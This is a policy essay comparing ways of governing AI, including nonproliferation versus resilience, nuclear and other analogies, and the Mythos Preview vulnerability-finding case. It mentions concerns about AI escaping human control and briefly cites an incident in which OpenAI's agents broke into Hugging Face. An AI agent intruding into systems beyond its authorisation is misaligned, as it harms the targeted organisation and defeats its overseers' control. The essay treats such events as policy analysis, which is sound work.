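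The two sides disagree less than their argument suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and that it gives policymakers time to build resilience, although Toner reads them as wanting to prevent the spread of AI indefinitely. The two sides still disagree about how much time restriction can gain and how much surveillance that time justifies. Toner finds that other advocates, when she presses them, often want a delay of only a year or two. Many of them worry at least as much about AI systems escaping human control, and she does not expect adaptation to help much with that.

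She also admits that the buffer may be too short, because new techniques could make models that everybody already has much better at hacking. *Beyond Model Restrictions* (Aspen Digital, 2026) describes a similar case from that year, in which Niels Provos reproduced findings like those of Mythos with two ordinary commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. He did it by improving the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a workspace. Measuring the buffer by comparing models can therefore overstate how much time defenders have.

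### What resilience consists of

Toner's argument builds on a distinction that *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) borrowed from climate policy. Governments can cut emissions, or they can build flood defences to limit the damage from warming that still occurs. With AI, a developer creates a capability, it spreads, and someone uses it in a way that causes an initial harm, which then has wider effects. Restriction targets the capability's creation and spread, while adaptation takes both as given and tries to reduce the damage that follows.

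Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a terrorist group wants to use AI to shut down a city's electricity. Avoidance could mean using international policing to deter the group or catch it early. Defence means repairing the flaws the group would exploit, so that the attack fails. Remedy means limiting the harm if the attack succeeds. Hospitals with backup generators and engineers who have practised restarting the grid can still save lives. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restriction, and they also recommend that companies release frontier models in stages to give people time to adapt.

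In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They argue that it gains a few months at best, and that one cheaper way of training models could undo it, causing more damage if nobody had prepared. Enforcing it seriously would mean restricting open-weight models and even paid access to capable ones, and governments would face the same demands again with the next powerful technology. Resilience instead spreads defences across society, and many of them work whether or not the attacker used AI.

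Kapoor and Narayanan's precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software strange inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download one, yet they have mainly helped defenders. The comparison is imperfect because an expert still had to turn a crash into a working attack, whereas Mythos Preview can do that too. They also concede that earlier transitions were painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

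Biological attacks are a harder case for advocates of resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and that governments can act on all of these now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists screening DNA orders as a resilience measure. But screening also restricts access, because it withholds a physical input from suspicious customers, much as nuclear suppliers withhold enriched uranium. Restricting synthetic DNA may work better than restricting the AI model, but only if nearly every supplier screens orders and attackers cannot easily make the DNA themselves.

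There is still a good case for restricting expert help with virology for longer than help with hacking, because the defences take longer to build and far fewer people lose something useful when a model refuses.

Resilience measures also have a poor record of being carried out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the number of people who have to act. Legislators must provide money, agencies must cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and utilities must change what they do, while a president can restrict one company with a single order. Restriction is also satisfying because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk. Aspen Digital found that Washington showed the same preference in its response to Mythos, putting limits on models ahead of help for operators of critical infrastructure.

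Time alone does not help much either. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals about two months after Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it used, because many organisations had not installed the fix.

### Could a lockdown last?

Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan all expect restrictions to weaken as AI gets cheaper. Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down* (2026), thinks governments may be able to prevent that by using advanced AI to police everyone else's access to it. A government with the best models could monitor the production and use of chips, watch for developers catching up, and speed up its own research to widen the gap. A fifteenth-century ruler could not use a printing press to stop others from printing. The US government lost control of encryption in the 1990s, but frontier AI may be easier to control because it depends on huge data centres, nervous investors and official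 goodwill.

Leicht expects governments to move towards a lockdown, though he does not want one. He thinks it will come in small steps, as officials respond to distillation, then jailbreaks, then the theft of weights, and never fully reverse the measures they took in each scare. Intelligence agencies and political appointees could end up deciding who may use the best AI, for classified reasons that outsiders could not challenge. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the independent groups METR and Redwood Research helped work out what had gone wrong. Leicht would feel much worse if an overconfident intelligence agency did that job instead.

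Leicht's argument is more convincing for the frontier than for older capabilities, because even a very powerful government cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. He is also writing about the United States, which could restrict its own companies and still leave terrorists free to use Chinese open-weight models. To prevent that, Washington would need Beijing's cooperation or some way of policing Chinese laboratories. Beijing could see such policing as the kind of bid for dominance that Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to answer with sabotage.

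Toner warns that permanently denying access would fail, while Leicht fears that it could succeed. Both could be right, because a government might keep the public from using frontier models for years while criminals used models a few months or years old. That would be a bad outcome, because the people who lost access would include those trying to defend themselves.

Leicht's remedies aim to spread power more widely. He wants civilian agencies to stay involved, Congress to pass a basic law soon, whistleblowers to be protected, and independent evaluators to become so good at testing models that governments have less reason to test them in secret. These measures would be useful even if restrictions were meant to be brief, because someone outside the agency that imposed them could ask whether they were still needed.

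### What countries would get in return

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers countries civilian nuclear technology in return for giving up nuclear weapons. Suppliers can provide that technology fairly safely because ordinary reactor fuel is not enriched enough to explode. Harmless and dangerous capabilities are harder to separate in a general-purpose AI model because the same weights contain both, so a supplier who shares a model for civilian use has usually shared its dangerous capabilities too.

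Access through a developer's own servers is the closest equivalent to reactor fuel, but that supply can stop suddenly, as it did when the order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models. Leicht mentions research into removing dangerous abilities from a model so that nobody can easily train them back in. If this worked, suppliers could release a useful open model and keep the dangerous abilities to themselves. Removal might be easier for virology, which most users never need, than for hacking, which uses much the same skills as ordinary programming.

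Access to chips is another possible offer. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a November summit in Barbados proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The managers of a shared pool could check who was running very large jobs, which would give outsiders some reassurance. But they would find it much harder to tell a student's use of a downloaded model from an attacker's.

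Without such an offer, restricting access places a heavy burden on countries with little AI of their own. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, complains that middle powers lost access to an important capability when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 trusted organisations. The Chinese scholar Qi Haotian, in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, warns that rules focused on containment could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and wants help building up regulators and technical skills. Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose that the United States or China promise to give up their own advanced AI, so their programme lacks even the treaty's distant prospect of disarmament.

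Holders of a restricted model can still share what it produces. If Anthropic's partners fix a flaw in a free program used worldwide, a clinic in Barbados benefits as soon as it installs the update. Sharing the fix provides less than sharing the model would, but it carries much less risk.

### Inspectors or standard-setters

OpenAI's leaders called for something like the IAEA in 2023, and the idea is still popular. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) shows that a candidate to lead the United Nations supported it by September. At the Barbados summit, the current secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a framework with independent oversight. He also wanted countries to share more information about serious incidents and near misses.

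In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Akash Wasil (2024) considers an international agency that might set safety standards, coordinate the response to emergencies and spread the benefits of AI. Its most distinctive job would be to check whether countries were keeping their promises, but it could not force them to comply. International inspectors found that Iran had broken its nuclear obligations, and years of sanctions and negotiation produced a deal that took effect in 2016. The United States withdrew two years later. The agency that monitors chemical weapons can launch an inspection at 12 hours' notice, but when it found Syria in violation, Russia blocked stronger measures at the Security Council.

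An AI inspectorate could visit the few data centres able to train a frontier model, but it could not find every copy of an open-weight model. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) concludes that AI and nuclear technology are too different for the same approach to governance to work. That seems too pessimistic about a limit on the largest training runs.

Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers, would rather model AI governance on the bodies that manage widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Telecommunication Union. ICAO has little power to punish countries that depart from its standards. Völkerrechtsblog explains that these countries only have to notify ICAO, and that the resulting publicity has helped make adoption nearly universal. At the telecommunications union, government representatives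 and companies write technical recommendations together. Bodies like these could agree on how to test a medical AI system or report an accident.

Aviation standards work partly through publicity, but also because airlines want to land abroad, and the United States can stop carriers from badly supervised countries from adding routes to the country. A developer that gives its model away doesn't need that kind of permission, and a terrorist has no interest in meeting standards. The aviation model therefore suits accidents and shoddy products better than deliberate misuse.

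Horowitz and Kahn's list also includes the US Food and Drug Administration, which is much stricter than ICAO. A company cannot sell a new medicine in America until the agency approves it. Applying that rule to AI models would create the kind of licensing that Kapoor and Narayanan fear, so critics of the nuclear comparison disagree about how tightly AI should be controlled.

Some nuclear security practices do not depend on controlling uranium. Zheng Lefeng, another contributor to the Brookings collection, attributes the success against nuclear terrorism to control of materials, each state's duty to regulate people and companies on its territory, and a shared conviction that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. Zheng doubts that this system can be applied directly to AI. Control of materials is the least transferable part, but governments could still accept responsibility for the laboratories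 within their borders. Kyle Chan, writing in the same collection, suggests that the United States and China agree on minimum safeguards so that attackers cannot simply pick the laxer country's models.

### A model that finds software flaws

The two approaches can be compared using Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. A restriction policy keeps the weights secret and limits who may use the model. Just Security reports that Anthropic began with 11 founding partners and 40 other organisations, but that at least one group gained unauthorised access through a supplier. The programme of Hendrycks and colleagues would add stricter identity checks and government tests of the safeguards. A resilience policy would temporarily accept the same limits but spend most of its money on repairs.

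Repairs quickly became the bottleneck. Aspen Digital cites Anthropic's figures for a search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, which had produced 23,019 possible flaws by 22 May. People had confirmed 1,587 of these as real and serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, and they had fixed 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

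The number of flaws maintainers can fix before attackers have a similar model depends on how fast they fix them and how long that buffer lasts. Maintainers fixed 75 flaws in six weeks, or about 50 a month. At that rate, they would have fixed roughly 250 during the buffer of about five months, or 16 per cent of the 1,587 confirmed flaws. A restriction that doubled the buffer would have raised this to 32 per cent. Fixing all 1,587 within five months would have required about 317 fixes a month, more than six times the early rate.

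The early rate is probably too low because many of the reports had only just arrived. But the formula shows why neither side can ignore the other. Few repairs will be finished before attackers get the model if the delay is very short or if hardly anybody is making repairs.

By month 6, October 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up. Anthropic had expected other companies to build similar models within six to 12 months, according to SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, while Fox had thought one to two years more realistic for open-weight models. Restriction could no longer keep this capability from a determined attacker, though it could still delay access to newer models. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand seemed to have reached a similar view in June. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos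 Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes their joint warning to mean they no longer think such abilities can be confined to well-meaning users.

At month 6, defenders urgently need to get fixes installed. Aspen Digital cites tracker data in which attackers exploit a newly published flaw in less than a day on average, while organisations take a median of 43 days to deal fully with flaws that attackers are known to be using. A small hospital needs help identifying the most important fixes and installing them. It also needs to disconnect machines it cannot update and practise working without computers.

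If Toner's estimate of a couple of years is right, a model as good as Mythos Preview may run on a gaming computer by April 2028 (month 24). A government still trying to withhold that level of ability would then have to monitor private homes. It could instead restrict whichever model was the most advanced at that point, which would restart the count at month 0.

By then a well-funded resilience programme could have fixed most of the old flaws in maintained software, and developers could be checking new code with similar models before releasing it. Water pumps and power stations that run on abandoned software would remain vulnerable until their owners replaced or isolated them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an attack that switches thermostats on and off until the power surges burn out a grid's transformers, which can take years to replace. A utility that ordered spare transformers in month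 0 might only just have received them.

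## What an imperfect comparison can still teach

A difference between AI and nuclear weapons counts against comparing them only if it undermines the conclusion someone wants to draw. AI has far more uses than a nuclear weapon, is much easier to copy and is held by many more kinds of actor. Critics of the proliferation frame often treat such a list as a refutation, but any two things that people compare will differ in most respects.

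The psychologist Dedre Gentner's 1983 theory of analogy helps identify which differences matter. She argued that a good analogy carries over the relations between things rather than their individual features. Physicists once pictured the atom as a tiny solar system, with light bodies circling a heavy one that attracts them. It didn't matter that the sun is hot and yellow. The comparison between chips and uranium also depends on a relation, namely that whoever controls the input can stop others from making the product. That is true of training a frontier model but not of running a downloaded one. A difference can also matter for one purpose and not for another. Chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation, which doesn't affect whether suppliers can withhold them but makes hidden ones harder for inspectors to find.

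### Hatz's defence of the comparison

Sophia Hatz (2025), of Uppsala University, argues in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that critics overlook what researchers use the comparison for. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that paired AI with terms such as "nonproliferation" and "IAEA", then checked their reference lists for more. She kept the 43 works that were mainly about AI's risks or governance, drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory, and made recommendations.

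These rules make sense for a review of lessons, but they favour authors who believed they had found one. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. That probably excluded any critic who argued only that the comparison misleads. The 43 works therefore show how researchers use the comparison, but not how often it helps.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a powerful technology. Katja Grace, for example, studied the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to keep fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb, and found that he had limited success at best. In another area, international security, Stafford and colleagues modelled a race that combines the mutual fear of nuclear rivals with the uncertainty and first-mover advantage of a patent race. In their model, spending on safety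 can increase overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

A third group of works considers international institutions and agreements, often with the IAEA as a model. Mauricio Baker argues that verifying compliance with an AI treaty might become no harder than nuclear verification if inspectors concentrate on chips and somebody develops the methods in advance. The remaining works are about safety regulation within a country. Some propose requiring AI developers to prove beforehand that certain risks stay below a set level, as nuclear regulators require of plant operators. These works compare AI with power stations, not bombs, so they don't support the proliferation frame even if their advice is good.

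According to Hatz, the comparison gives researchers a vocabulary for strategy, helps them recognize policies that fail, and leads them to consider more options. She argues that none of these uses requires AI to closely resemble nuclear technology.

Her claim is most convincing for vocabulary. Waltz's idea of a force that can survive an attack, for instance, suggests a precise question about AI: what could a country still do after a rival had disabled its largest data centres? The question is useful whatever the answer, but borrowing a concept does not answer the questions it suggests. Stafford and colleagues' result about safety spending applies to AI companies only if they behave like the competitors in the model, and nuclear history cannot show whether they do.

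The warnings depend on more similarity than Hatz suggests, though not necessarily between the technologies. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it, and Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They infer that rivals will also reject AI agreements that lock in one country's lead. That inference can hold even if AI models don't resemble bombs, but only if today's governments are about as suspicious as Stalin's.

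Sometimes a difference between the two cases strengthens the warning. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He uses this to reject the idea that developers could leave safety research until just before they build very powerful AI, relying on secrecy to keep rivals from catching up. The Manhattan Project was penetrated even though it had army guards and censored its scientists' letters. A company whose staff go home each evening and change jobs freely is unlikely to keep its secrets any better.

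A comparison can suggest new policy options even when the two cases have almost nothing in common, but for that reason it provides no evidence that an option would work. Zaidi and Dafoe show that between 1944 and 1951 serious people discussed proposals that would normally have seemed naive, including an international monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. This is a reason to consider a similar proposal for AI but not to adopt it, especially since the original failed.

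Hatz's defence therefore does little to support the frame as a description of AI, which she accepts is a general-purpose technology. It doesn't support the frame as a prediction either, because someone still has to check each premise against facts about AI. But it does show that people can learn from nuclear history without believing that AI is like a bomb. For example, in *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws practical advice from decades of arms-control verification. He recommends taking tedious arguments over definitions seriously and doing the technical work before a political opening appears, which would be sensible for almost any treaty.

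### The case that the comparison does harm

Rebecca Gibbons thinks the Manhattan Project has beaten all other analogies for AI. Her article in the defence publication War on the Rocks, *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), gives examples from the US government. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* explains that the commission wanted a centralised, state-led effort to coordinate private companies.

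Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, yet she finds one of them helpful. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that others might later use to harm millions. She thinks one person has too much responsibility in both cases. She wants the US government to have more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, whereas the commission, which also draws on nuclear history, wants to speed up.

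*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (Bennett School, Cambridge, 2026) objects to the related metaphor of an arms race. The essay suggests that people mistakenly project the leading AI companies' fight for market share onto countries. It argues that the metaphor does the most harm to middle powers (roughly, every wealthy or middle-income country except the United States and China), because it makes their choice seem to be which side to join. Their economic security depends more on finding the weak points in their supply chains, since about two thirds of world trade in manufactured goods consists of components. The essay recommends enforcing competition law, backing open models and using public procurement to support domestic suppliers.

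This is good advice for a finance ministry, but the essay offers little evidence that the metaphor prevents governments from following it. Its main example of failure is Britain, which invests in computing power without ensuring that public bodies will use what researchers develop. That sounds like ordinary poor coordination between departments. The essay also praises Vietnam for supporting a national AI company while keeping its foreign partnerships, so the metaphor has not stopped at least one middle power. An arms race is also vertical spread, whereas people who worry about proliferation are usually thinking of new holders.

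Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University give the most detailed critique, describing a "nuclear analogy trap" in a Peking University journal. They identify two errors. The first is to group AI with nuclear technology because both are "disruptive". Being disruptive means only that each stood out from the other technologies of its time, and they need not have anything else in common. The second is to treat the rivalry between the United States and China as a repeat of the cold war, although the two economies depend on each other and many other countries and companies matter.

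Su and Jia expect these errors to have practical costs. Officials may treat AI as a matter of national security and restrict the open publication that helps it improve. Governments may spend heavily on AI and miss the next important technology. Smaller countries may remember how the Non-Proliferation Treaty treated latecomers and hurry to develop AI before similar rules exclude them. Talk of nonproliferation would then cause the race it was supposed to prevent. This is plausible, but Su and Jia do not name a country that has done this.

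Other critics would still compare AI with a nuclear danger, but a different one. *Today's AI Threat*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares AI with nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, instead of with nuclear war. On this view, harm from AI would spread unpredictably through connected systems, as when false information makes people distrust all news. The article warns that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

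### Whether a frame changes what governments do

All of these critics assume that the words people use for AI affect policy. Experiments give this some support. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky found that people who read a description of a city's crime as a "beast" favoured policing and punishment more than those who read that it was a "virus". But the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* points out that most people in both groups preferred policing and punishment, and that the "virus" wording only reduced the majority. Later attempts to repeat the experiment produced mixed results.

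A larger experiment tested how politicians respond to messages about AI itself. Researchers working with an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, according to *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and others only described the organisation. *Setting the Agenda for AI* reports that stories influenced legislators as much as technical information did. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), an article based on the experiment, adds that arguments about economic competition and about ethical harm engaged legislators equally, whatever their party. The researchers did not test a nuclear comparison, and legislators who show interest in an email may never pass a law on the subject.

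A stronger example of a mistaken belief that changed policy is the American rush to build the atomic bomb, driven partly by fear that Germany would have one first. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recounts that Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after his advisers estimated that a bomb would take three to four years. The Americans' mistake was factual, however, and did not come from a poor metaphor. A government that overestimates China's progress in AI could make the same mistake without ever mentioning nuclear weapons.

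Su and Jia offer the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 as their example of cold-war thinking in policy. The rule resembled nuclear export control, but the nuclear comparison probably does not explain it. Washington had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, seven months before OpenAI's leaders called for something like the IAEA. The officials who wrote the rule also exempted open-weight models, which were then less powerful than the best closed ones, because they judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks for the time being. Nobody reasons that way about enriched uranium, so the comparison did not simply mislead the officials.

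The Trump administration dropped the rule but kept using nuclear language. In November 2025 the president launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compared it to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition". The mission was to connect the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data for researchers to use with AI, which is very different from building a secret weapon. Officials may use the comparison mainly to win money and attention for things they already want to do. Su and Jia recognise this possibility, distinguishing people who sincerely believe a historical parallel from those who choose one to support a policy they already favour. If most officials are in the second group, persuading them to drop the comparison would change their speeches more than their decisions.

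There is fair evidence that a frame can draw attention to an issue and make some responses seem more natural, but little evidence that the nuclear comparison has caused a particular AI policy. This lack of evidence weakens both the case against the comparison and Hatz's claim that nuclear precedents help make bold proposals acceptable.

### Biological weapons, aviation and malicious software

Su and Jia recommend explaining AI through comparisons that do not frighten people, such as the internet, biotechnology or food safety. But a reassuring comparison can mislead as badly as an alarming one. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) follows a better rule by choosing the comparison to suit the question. He uses nuclear technology to think about irreversible harm, the Industrial Revolution for work, and the history of computing for who controls production and who merely uses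 what is produced. Even so, several of the measures he derives from the nuclear comparison, including incident reports and outside audits, are at least as familiar from aviation.

Biological weapons resemble AI in some ways that nuclear weapons do not. Their makers need no rare material like plutonium, because many pathogens occur in nature, and much of the equipment is standard in laboratories and breweries. A small sample can multiply, although growing and spreading it takes skill. The cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, two years before its sarin attack there, but it had used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Thousands of universities and companies practise the underlying science, which is also the basis of much of modern medicine. Attackers have an advantage at first, because a new vaccine takes months or years to develop.

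The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 deals with the overlap between peaceful and military uses by banning germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which came close to exposure in 1979 when anthrax leaked from a military site and killed more than 60 people. The convention may still have helped make these weapons disreputable, and few governments are now suspected of having them. For AI, this suggests that a ban on certain uses can influence many governments without inspection, but can't be relied on to stop a determined one.

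Aviation also has a bottleneck, because only a few companies can build large airliners or their engines. In this respect it resembles training a frontier model. It is much less like running one, since each aircraft takes months to build and nobody can copy it like a computer file. Civilian flying is very valuable, and airlines are easy to identify and license. Apart from hijackings and bombings, the main danger is accidents.

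Aviation's most useful lesson is how an industry can learn from those accidents. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA instead of to the regulator that could punish them. This addresses the problem Sagan found in the armed forces, where people hid errors from their superiors. Hatz cites a proposal by Ortega that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. Aviation also shows the danger of identical products sharing a fault. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after the same software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Regulators were able to ground the whole fleet because they knew where every aircraft was, but nobody could find and withdraw every copy of a faulty open-weight model.

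Malicious software is the closest match to AI in how easily it can be copied. Writing it takes a computer and some skill, and the only scarce ingredient is a flaw that the targeted software's maker has not yet found. Copies are perfect and free, and governments, criminal gangs and teenagers all have them. One fix can protect millions of machines, but attackers benefit when people are slow to install it. Unlike AI, malicious software has almost no legitimate civilian use apart from security testing.

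The history of malicious software shows what can happen after a theft. In April 2017 an anonymous group published hacking tools it had taken from the NSA. Other attackers used one of these tools in the WannaCry attack in May and the NotPetya attack in June. NotPetya spread from Ukraine and crippled the shipping company Maersk. The NSA had built the tool for its own operations and had no way to recall it.

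Governments have also tried weapons-style controls on hacking tools. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, added certain items related to "intrusion software" to its list. Security researchers protested that they might need a licence to warn a foreign company about a flaw, and in 2017 the group exempted such warnings. Restrictions on AI models with hacking skills are likely to run into the same difficulty, because defenders use those skills too.

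| | AI | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Aviation | Malicious software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Chips for training, but few to run a model | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Few; skill matters more | A few makers of airliners and engines | Almost none, except unknown flaws |
| Ease of copying | Nearly free once someone has the weights | Each bomb needs more material | Germs multiply, but handling them takes skill | Very hard | Free |
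| Civilian value | Very high and spread across the economy | High for reactors, almost none for bombs | High for biology, none for the weapons | Very high, mostly in transport | Low, apart from security testing |
| Kinds of holder | Companies, governments and individuals | Nine governments | Some governments in the past; small groups have tried | Licensed airlines, armed forces and private owners | Governments, criminals and individuals |
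| Attack and defence | Depends on the use | Attack is easier, but retaliation deters it | Attack is easier at first | Accidents matter more than attacks | Attack is easier until users install a fix |

None of the columns matches AI in every row. The nuclear precedent is most useful for questions about large, visible projects, such as how two rival governments could check each other's biggest training runs. Even there, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building an international system. Biological weapons are a better guide to keeping dangerous help from a few people while leaving the related science open to everyone else. For an AI that assists with pathogens, the comparison is nearly literal, since the weapon would be biological.

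The comparison with aviation is useful for questions about accidents and unreliable products, and the comparison with malicious software is useful for deciding what to do after a capability has escaped. A single event can call for both. In the weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI needed something like the pilots' system to pass on what one team had already seen. Once the agents were inside, Hugging Face, like any victim of malicious software, needed to find the intruder, fix the vulnerability and warn others who might have the same one.
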